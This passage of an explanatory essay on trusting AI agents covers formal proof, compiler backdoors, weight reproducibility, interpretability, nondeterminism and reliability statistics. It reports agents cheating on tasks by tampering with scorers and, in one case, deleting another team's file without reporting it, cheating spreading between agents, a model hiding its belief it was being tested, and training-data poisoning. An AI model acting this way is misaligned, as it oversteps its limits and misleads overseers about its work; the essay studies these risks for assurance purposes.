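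Changing proved code can also take a lot of work. One new kernel function took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, and it took about one person-year. AI systems can now write some proofs of this kind, which should reduce the work, but people still have to decide what to prove.

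Bloomfield and Rushby name their three verification tasks intent (the specification fits the requirements), correctness (the code fits the specification) and innocuity (anything extra is harmless). The seL4 proof mainly establishes correctness. It also covers much of innocuity, since the verified code can do nothing that the specification does not allow. People must still check most of intent. The seL4 project still tests verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what its developers wanted.

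seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else could go wrong. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel in a proper initial state. They also assume that no device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly. The proof that secrets don't leak excludes leaks through timing, when one program learns something from how long another takes. The original proof also had to assume a correct compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code.

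### The dispute over program proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), published 30 years before the seL4 proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against relying on proofs that programs are correct. They said that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because somebody has written a proof. Mathematicians come to believe it as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. This process also exposes mistakes. They argued that nobody will do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull. In one of the paper's scenarios, a programmer gives a verifier a 300-line program and comes back to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". De Millo and his colleagues doubted that this should reassure him.

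The seL4 proof fits their description well. It has 200,000 lines, and Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, estimates that it would fill about 3,500 printed pages. But no human has to read them, because a small program checks every line. People can concentrate on the checker, the assumptions and the specification. The objection has more force against the specification, since seL4's abstract specification is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code. It needs careful human readers for the reasons that the 1979 paper gives.

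The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a fierce critic of that paper, wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, so that both stayed simple. The seL4 team worked in a similar way and found that making the code provable repeatedly led to a cleaner design.

Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about abstract objects, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show that a particular chip behaves as its description says. Supporters of verification protested that they had never claimed otherwise. The seL4 project concedes the point, noting that a cosmic ray could alter the computer's memory and make the proof's predictions fail.

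Fetzer was right that proof can't guarantee what a machine will do, but it can greatly reduce how much people have to check by observation. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every category it had not verified, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is good evidence that the proof works and that reviewers should look for defects in its assumptions.

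### Clean source and a corrupt program

Methods that check only source code can miss flaws added by the compiler, because computers run the compiled program. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this. He started with a compiler that recognises the source code of the login program and secretly adds a second password. Nobody could find the flaw by reading the login program's source, though it would be visible in the compiler's source.

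He then made the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both tricks whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. An attacker can compile and install this version once, then delete every trace of the tricks from the source. Anyone who later compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler gets another corrupt compiler, which still produces corrupt login programs.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* overstates the problem when it concludes that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." David Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a way to detect the paper's compiler attack using a second compiler from an unrelated source. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, the final program should match it bit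 for bit. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. For seL4, a tool instead checks the compiled code against the C code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

A related practice, the reproducible build, helps when somebody else has compiled the program. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, defines a build as reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Several people can then compile the source independently and compare results, which will expose an attacker who has broken into one build server. A digital signature is weaker evidence, because it lets the shop confirm only that a file is exactly the one the holder of a secret key signed, and a company can sign a corrupt program without knowing it.

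### Which weights are running

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are also stored in files, so signatures work on them as they do on programs. The operator of the refund agent can compute a short fingerprint of the weights to confirm that today's model is the one employees evaluated last month. This addresses one worry about relying on a model's record, that the vendor may have replaced the model since. But a shop that rents its model over the internet never sees the file, so it has to rely on the vendor to say whether the model has changed.

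Reproducing the weights from their sources is much harder. Hatta points out that the weights depend on the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers, the software tools and even the type of processor. If a company releases only some of these, nobody else can check whether the published weights came from the training process it describes. Researchers have exactly reproduced a few models, including one commercial one, but most people cannot afford to retrain a large language model. Training is also vulnerable to a version of Thompson's attack, in which somebody corrupts the model by planting harmful examples in the data while the training code stays clean.

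Hatta argues that nobody can audit a model with a trillion numbers by reading it, so the only possible audit is to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. That would be valuable, but it would establish less than it does for ordinary software. With a reproducible build, the shop can trace the refund tool to source code in which a reviewer can find the $100 limit. Exact retraining would let the shop trace the agent's weights to billions of documents and a list of settings, but the shop still couldn't tell from these when the agent will issue a refund.

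### Reading weights

The methods that work on code mostly fail on weights, for reasons that have little to do with Rice's theorem. A model reads a limited number of tokens and computes its probabilities for the next one in a limited number of operations, so in principle somebody could check every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. A proof could avoid trying them one by one, as the invariant did for the refund routine, but it would need a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has a formal definition of a customer asking for a refund.

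Test coverage is even less useful for an agent that runs on a language model. The code that runs the model performs largely the same multiplications and additions on every input, only with different numbers, so a single test message can execute almost every statement in it. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the agent will treat the next customer.

In the refund tool, the 100 in "price above 100" only sets the limit. If a programmer changes it to 150, the limit rises to $150 and everything else stays the same. A weight in a language model has no assigned meaning, and it may contribute to answers about refunds, recipes and French grammar. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a model do, often by studying activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input.

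Their most ambitious aim was to break a model down into understandable components and describe how these interact to produce its behaviour. This would have been the closest equivalent to reading its source code. Two leading teams have now moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December 2026, towards research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

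A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, but Lindsey argues that partial results have become more urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss problems. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems.

One promising technique translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its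 release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods.

They needed to, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor models in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

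Even a perfectly accurate description would cover only the activations it came from. If a monitor detected that the refund agent had classed a customer's claim about the cracked kettle as a lie, the shop could hold that payment and have an employee review the case. But the shop still couldn't predict from this how the agent will treat the next customer. By contrast, one reading of the refund tool's code shows that no single payment will ever exceed $100.

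## Determinism, repeatability and predictability

People often say agents are harder to trust than fixed code because language models are random. A fixed refund routine treats the same request the same way every time, while an agent may refund a cracked kettle today and ask for a photograph tomorrow.

This explanation mixes up two properties. A system is deterministic if the same input and state always give the same output. It is predictable to the extent that an observer can tell beforehand what it will do. Engineers have largely worked out how to make a language model deterministic, but determinism makes the model hardly any more predictable.

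### Deliberate randomness

Much of the randomness is there by choice. For each possible next token, a model computes a score z, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the example of an invented support agent that chooses between four next steps, each treated as a single token.

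| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Pass the case to a human | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At a temperature of 1, this agent would deny about one in 50 identical requests. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so software usually handles that setting by always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding).

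Even the random draws are repeatable in principle. An algorithm generates a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An operator who wants repeatable output can switch the sampling off, or keep it and record the seed.

### Why the likeliest token can change

With sampling off, the same request should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because of how computers add.

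Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds this to 1000, and loses the other two fours in the same way. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and rounds the total of 1008 to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

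The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together, in batches, because this is much more efficient. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two processors and adds up rows of four numbers. If the batch has only one row, the chip splits it between the processors so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and computes a + b + c + d. The same row can give slightly different results depending on what else is in the batch.

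Usually only the last digits of the scores change, and the most likely token stays the same. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can switch which one ranks first. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. Once the model produces "butter", the rest of the text builds on that word.

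Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged almost completely.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that the variation is not mainly caused by parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had believed. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives bit-for-bit identical results. The whole server is also deterministic when it receives exactly the same set of requests. But a user can't see or control the other requests in the batch, so the variation looks random to them.

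*CORUN*'s example involves a batch of several requests, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests with one request at a time in which answers could still differ, depending on whether the server processed the start of a request afresh or reused stored results from an earlier request. This matters for agents because the harness resends much of the same conversation with every call.

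### Making answers repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, though the texts later differed in other ways.

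The company then replaced the addition routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Other teams soon reduced the slowdown caused by deterministic inference. SGLang is a widely used program for running language models on servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, also from September 2025, reported an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with about 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. SGLang's deterministic mode also let users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable even with sampling on. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

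A single request that needed a repeatable answer could slow down all the others in its batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes recent ones in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the corrected text. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check, and with LLM-42 the server still produced 911 tokens a second.

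CoRun, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, avoids rechecking by processing each new prompt alone and then padding every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more output than fixing the order for every batch size. The dummy entries waste computation when few requests are active, so CoRun suits large batches of tests better than a chat service with little traffic.

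None of these results showed that a server would be deterministic under all conditions. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) defined determinism precisely in *Vosti*. Two requests with the same text and the same starting state for the random draws must get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both answers reach, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular server program. Most configurations passed every test with a Llama model, but all failed some tests of every kind with a small Gemma model. In vLLM's deterministic mode, for example, none of 90 comparisons matched when the server cut long prompts into pieces of different sizes. A score mismatch does not always change the text, and Qin and colleagues do not call every mismatch a bug.

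Their own server program matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models, and comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition. The proof assumes that the compiler and the graphics chip work properly, and the program runs on only one such chip. It is also slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang, but it is good evidence that engineers can eliminate random variation.

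### Why determinism is not enough

Determinism guarantees the same answer next time, but that answer may still be bad. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that gave every token a score of zero would perfectly meet their definition of determinism.

Determinism guarantees the refund agent's model will give the same output only if it receives exactly the same text again, and customers rarely write the same message twice. Even if they did, the harness might add a different date, name or order history. "My kettle arrived cracked" and "There's a crack in the kettle you sent" mean much the same to an employee, but they are different inputs to the model. A deterministic model could refund one customer and question the other every time, and nobody can rule this out by reading its weights.

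Experiments suggest that rewording an agent's instructions can substantially change some of its behaviour. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents left to direct themselves in simulated public services. Each model kept its general habits under every rewording of the prompt. For example, one kept producing files, while another mostly reread the records it had. But in an education scenario, one model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Random sampling is unlikely to explain such large differences. The tests used small models such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2024 and 2025, so current models may be more consistent.

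Average benchmark scores can hide an agent's sensitivity to wording. *AgentDiff* (2026) points out that two agents can score equally well even if one keeps its answer when the wording changes and the other reasons differently each time. Mistakes also matter more when a model acts repeatedly, because an agent that misreads an instruction at the start can carry the error through all its later actions (*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, 2026).

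Randomness and unpredictability can therefore occur separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | The four-path refund routine | The refund agent with greedy decoding on a deterministic server |
| **Random** | A program that picks 2% of refunds at random for review | A refund agent with sampling, whose error rate shifts with the wording of requests |

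The refund routine is deterministic and predictable. Anyone who knows an order's age and price can work out what the routine will do, including for orders not yet placed. It treats an order differently on day 31 than on day 30, but a reviewer can see this in the code.

The shop can predict exactly what the deterministic agent would do with any message it already has by running a copy of the agent on that message. This is useful for rehearsing known cases, but the shop can't use it to predict what the agent will do with messages that haven't arrived yet.

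The program that picks refunds for review is random, but the shop can still plan around it. Each refund has a 2% chance of being picked, so out of 20,000 refunds a year, the program will pick about 20,000 × 0.02 = 400. The standard deviation, or how far the total typically strays from 400, is √(20,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 20. In about 95 years out of 100, the total will be between 360 and 440. Nobody can tell which refunds the program will pick, so a dishonest employee can't avoid the checks. The program is also fixed code, because its programmers wrote both branches and the odds of taking each.

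An agent could be trustworthy in the same way. If it made unwanted refunds at a steady rate of one per thousand requests, the shop could budget for about 20 a year without knowing which customers would receive them. Joshi and colleagues call this distributional reproducibility, meaning that individual answers vary but their frequencies stay the same. Tests and track records are needed to find out whether a real agent's error rate is low and steady.

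An agent is hardest to rely on when its error rate is unstable. Suppose a shop's agent handles complaints about kettles well, but the shop starts selling headphones and customers describe faults in new ways. Last year's error rate may be little help in predicting this year's. Greedy decoding on a deterministic server would remove the randomness from the agent's output, but it would not help the shop forecast the agent's mistakes.

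Nobody can tell from a model's design how it will respond to an untried input. This is a greater obstacle to trust than randomness, the common explanation, because random choices with known odds are fairly easy to accept.

### The value of exact replay

Determinism is still worth having in some situations. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong kettle, and a programmer suspects that a sentence in the customer's message caused the error. The programmer can delete the sentence and rerun the conversation. If the agent now picks the right kettle, the deletion made the difference. Without determinism, the second run might have gone differently anyway, so the programmer would need many runs of each version to tell whether the sentence mattered.

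Likewise, when programmers update the harness, they can rerun old conversations and attribute any change in behaviour to the update. An auditor can check that a particular model produces the action recorded in the shop's log, and other researchers can confirm a reported failure themselves.

Replaying an agent's run takes more than reusing the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal list other things that vary between runs, including the text the harness assembles, the available tools, and the results those tools return. A web page or database record, for example, can change even if the seed is the same. The shop therefore has to save the full input to each model call, the result of each tool call, and the versions of the model and the software. During a replay, the harness should supply the saved results instead of calling the tools, or it might pay the refund again.

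CoRun's guarantee does not cover a change of hardware, software version or number format, so an auditor who wants a replay five years later may need the old equipment. Replay also reproduces a mistake without explaining it. If the shop only wants to know whom the agent paid and how much, an ordinary log is enough.

### The case against deterministic testing

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference can make testing misleading. A language model gives each possible answer some probability, and greedy decoding shows only one of them. If that answer is harmless, a tester who checks only that answer will record no risk, even if one in a hundred sampled answers would be harmful.

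The risk grows with repetition. If each sampled answer has a probability q of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.01 and k = 16, this is about 15%. A customer who wants a refund for goods that never broke could keep asking in new conversations.

The arithmetic is correct, and it is a strong argument against testing an agent with greedy decoding and then running it with sampling, but a weaker one against determinism itself. If the live agent also uses greedy decoding on a deterministic server, it will never give the harmful answer to that exact message, so the test result holds for that message. The remaining danger is from other wordings, which a dishonest customer can also try. Joshi and colleagues correctly add that once an attack on a deterministic system works, it works every time, but with sampling, an attacker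 can often repeat a failed attack until it succeeds.

In the paper's results, one model gives harmful answers to 3% of attack prompts with greedy decoding and to 28% when it gets eight sampled attempts. The paper describes these results as simulations, so they illustrate its argument but do not measure how real models behave. The comparison also gives sampling eight chances to fail and greedy decoding only one.

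The argument's larger problem is that it treats determinism and greedy decoding as nearly the same thing. With a seed for each request, as in SGLang, a tester can sample 100 answers to the same message, find the rare bad one, and reproduce it exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that exact replay is essential for regression tests and forensic analysis. The shop can have both varied sampling and exact replay if it tests the agent at the temperature it will use with customers, with many wordings and seeds, and logs enough of each run to repeat any that go wrong.

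## What tests and track records can show

The shop's assurance case includes one claim that depends on the model itself, which is that fewer than one request in a thousand leads the agent to refund something the customer did not ask for. Nobody can establish this by reading the model's weights, and running the model on a deterministic server doesn't show how it will handle new messages. The shop has to watch the agent work and count its mistakes. The conclusions it can draw from that count depend on simple statistics and on assumptions about the tests that are often false in practice.

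### How many clean runs are enough

If every run has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails on average once in a thousand requests has a 90% chance of handling 100 requests without a failure, so 100 requests without a failure are hardly any evidence that an agent fails less often than that. Its chance of handling 1,000 requests without a failure is still 37%.

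By convention, a test excludes a failure rate at 95% confidence if a system with that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Time at 20,000 requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 18 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 150 years |
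| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion | 150,000 years |

To support its claim, the shop needs employees to read about 3,000 conversations and find no unwanted refund. Allowing for one unwanted refund in the sample raises the number to about 4,700, and allowing for two raises it to about 6,300. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed in the presence of failures "astronomical", which seems too pessimistic at this scale. But the shop has to choose the sample size beforehand. If it keeps adding conversations until the result looks good enough, its real confidence will be lower than 95%.

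The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread it as the probability that this agent's failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the shop also needs an estimate, made before the test, of how good the agent was likely to be.

### The odds of another clean stretch

Statisticians call such a starting view a prior. A common choice for someone who knows nothing is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each clean run then shifts weight towards the lower rates. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

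∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If m equals n, the result is just over one half. So 30,000 clean refunds give about even odds of another 30,000, and only about 1 chance in 11 of another 300,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same rule of thumb, taken from a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini, to calculate that testing software against aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take 115,000 years. Even after that long without a failure, the software would have only a 50% chance of running another billion hours without one. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli also argued in 1993 that such testing is infeasible.

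The uniform prior is very pessimistic. It assigns a 50% chance to the agent getting most requests wrong, a failure the shop would notice within an hour. With a more favourable prior, the same test results would justify more confidence in the agent, but the shop would need a reason for choosing that prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

For fixed code, understanding the design can provide such a reason. Suppose that after reading and testing the refund tool, reviewers are 95% confident that it has no faults, but have no idea how often it would fail if they are wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this confidence with a clean test record, using worst-case assumptions for everything the reviewers don't know.

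Let c be their prior confidence that the tool is faultless, and let p be its failure rate if it is not. A faulty tool survives n test runs with probability x = (1 − p)ⁿ, and it survives those plus another kn runs with probability xᵏ⁺¹. A faultless tool survives everything. So if the first n runs are clean, the probability that the next kn will be clean is

(c + (1 − c)xᵏ⁺¹) / (c + (1 − c)x)

Since nobody knows x, the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. Spreading the remaining doubt over several failure rates cannot make the result any lower, because xᵏ⁺¹ is a convex function of x. For c = 0.95 and k = 10, the minimum is about 0.96, at x ≈ 0.78. The worst case is an intermediate failure rate, because a tool that failed often would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one that failed extremely rarely would probably get through the next stretch too. With 30,000 test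 runs, the worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in 120,000 runs. Such a fault has a 78% chance of going undetected in the test and a 91% chance of causing a failure in the next 300,000 runs.

The guarantee is 96% rather than 1 chance in 11 almost entirely because of the prior. Even without any tests, the reviewers' confidence would guarantee a 95% chance of clean running. The table shows the minimum chance for k = 10 when reviewers are less confident.

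| Prior confidence that the system is faultless | Guaranteed chance that the next 10n runs are clean |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

For a language model, there is no obvious source for the prior. In this calculation, "faultless" means a failure rate of exactly zero, and nobody has good reason to believe that an agent will never misunderstand a customer. A good record for the developer's earlier models gives some reason for optimism, but new models sometimes behave worse than old ones. The shop can therefore use conservative Bayesian inference for its refund tool, but it has to rely on the plain 3/p rule for the model. For a target failure rate of one in a thousand, that rule requires about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is manageable.

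### Starting small

Aircraft makers need confidence about a billion hours of operation, but they can build it in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about the next. The few aircraft of a new type that fly in its first year might log 100,000 hours in total. If engineers already have strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing supports a prediction about ten times as many hours, enough to cover that first year. Ten test rigs can complete the testing in six weeks. If the first year is also failure-free, it supports a prediction for the larger fleet in the second year.

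The result again depends on the prior. If we start out 95% confident that the system is faultless, it has at least a 95% chance of getting through every stage without a failure. Under the uniform prior, a system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching a billion hours without one.

Koopman, who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it if engineers have justified confidence beforehand. They concede his point that early users face more risk than later ones, since engineers can at first justify only a higher estimate of the failure rate. But they consider this ethically acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start and later experience reduces the estimate. Their answer depends on the engineers'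 initial confidence being sound, because otherwise the first passengers are taking part in a test without knowing it.

Operators also learn from failures. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying after a fault is found. Aviation can do this because companies must report incidents and regulators can order corrections or ground a fleet.

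The shop can start small without strong prior beliefs about the agent's reliability, because each failure costs little and a small trial limits the total loss while the shop collects a record. If it gives the agent 1,000 requests in the first month and 5% of them end in a wrong refund of at most $100, it loses at most $5,000 and knows not to continue.

### Measured reliability of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, which is close to the shop's situation, a simulated airline customer asks for help, and the agent can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations.

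The researchers ran each task five times and turned random sampling off where the model allowed it. They scored how consistently each task came out with the formula

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p̂ = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give only 0.04. Five successes score 1, but so do five failures, so the score means little without the success rate beside it. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until several readers noticed the mistake.

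The study's main finding is that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

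Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows success rates from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The highest score for consistent outcomes is also 0.87. An agent would get that score if four-fifths of its tasks always came out the same way and the rest succeeded in four runs out of five. Scores also depend on the kind of work. GPT-5.5 has an overall reliability score of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other.

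These differences look small partly because most agents' robustness scores are already close to the maximum, which leaves little room for the average to rise. The best agent falls short of a perfect score by 0.13, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31.

A shop that wants the agent to pass doubtful cases to employees needs it to recognize when it may be wrong. The researchers tested this by asking each agent how confident it was after every task, then comparing its confidence in its successes and failures. An agent that was always more confident in its successes than in its failures would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, so a rule such as "ask a person when unsure" would miss many of the mistakes.

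The study can compare agents, but it can't show whether one meets the shop's target. Five runs of each of the study's 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 runs. Even if all 130 had been clean and independent, they would exclude only failure rates above about 2.3%. In *New Paper*, an explainer on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Confirming such rates would take roughly 3,000 to 300,000 clean runs for each agent. The three doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach these rates, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. They acknowledge, however, that a straight-line projection of the trend would bring agents to full reliability in three years. The study did not cover models released since, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

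### Measured rates of cheating

An agent can also finish a task by cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

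Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating every variant five times.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

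The differences between the top and the bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. Differences between models ranked next to each other may not mean much, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A shop choosing a model could reasonably use these figures to rule out the worst models. But it can't multiply 0.8% by its 20,000 requests and expect 160 cheats a year, because it has no reason to think its own requests resemble the 25 scenarios.

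### Inputs that match real use

A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must draw their cases at random from an accurate profile, and that using the system "randomly" doesn't achieve this. For example, employees who invent test messages will probably write clear sentences about one product at a time, whereas real customers write "same as last time, still leaking" or attach a photograph of the wrong box.

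The shop's move into headphones shows how a change in the profile can raise the rate of unwanted refunds. Suppose the agent makes an unwanted refund in 1 of every 5,000 complaints about kettles and 1 of every 100 about headphones. If headphones make up 1% of complaints, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.3 per thousand. If they grow to 30% of complaints, the rate is about 3.1 per thousand, ten times higher and well over the shop's limit. The shop could catch this by keeping a separate count for each product, but the 3/p rule would then apply to each count, so the number of conversations the shop must read would grow quickly.

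The rule also works only if one run does not affect another, which stops being true when agents read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. Among those that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

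If a shop tests a single agent 3,000 times and then runs 50 agents that share a notebook, its test results are for a different system. In the single-agent tests, one bad refund doesn't lead to others. With a shared notebook, all 50 agents could copy one agent's shortcut within hours, so failures would come in clusters and the average failure rate would be a poor guide to the worst week.

### Noticing every failure

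A record contains only the failures that somebody noticed. In software testing, the oracle is whatever decides whether a test succeeded, and for the refund agent it is an employee reading a conversation. If a fraction p of conversations contain an unwanted refund and employees spot each one with probability s, the chance that a record of n conversations looks clean is (1 − sp)ⁿ. The number of conversations needed then rises from 3/p to about 3/(sp), so employees who notice 80% of bad refunds need to read about 3,750 conversations instead of 3,000. The shop can measure s by planting known mistakes in the sample. But if employees never notice some kind of mistake, such as a refund for the wrong one of two identical kettles, they won't find it by reading more conversations.

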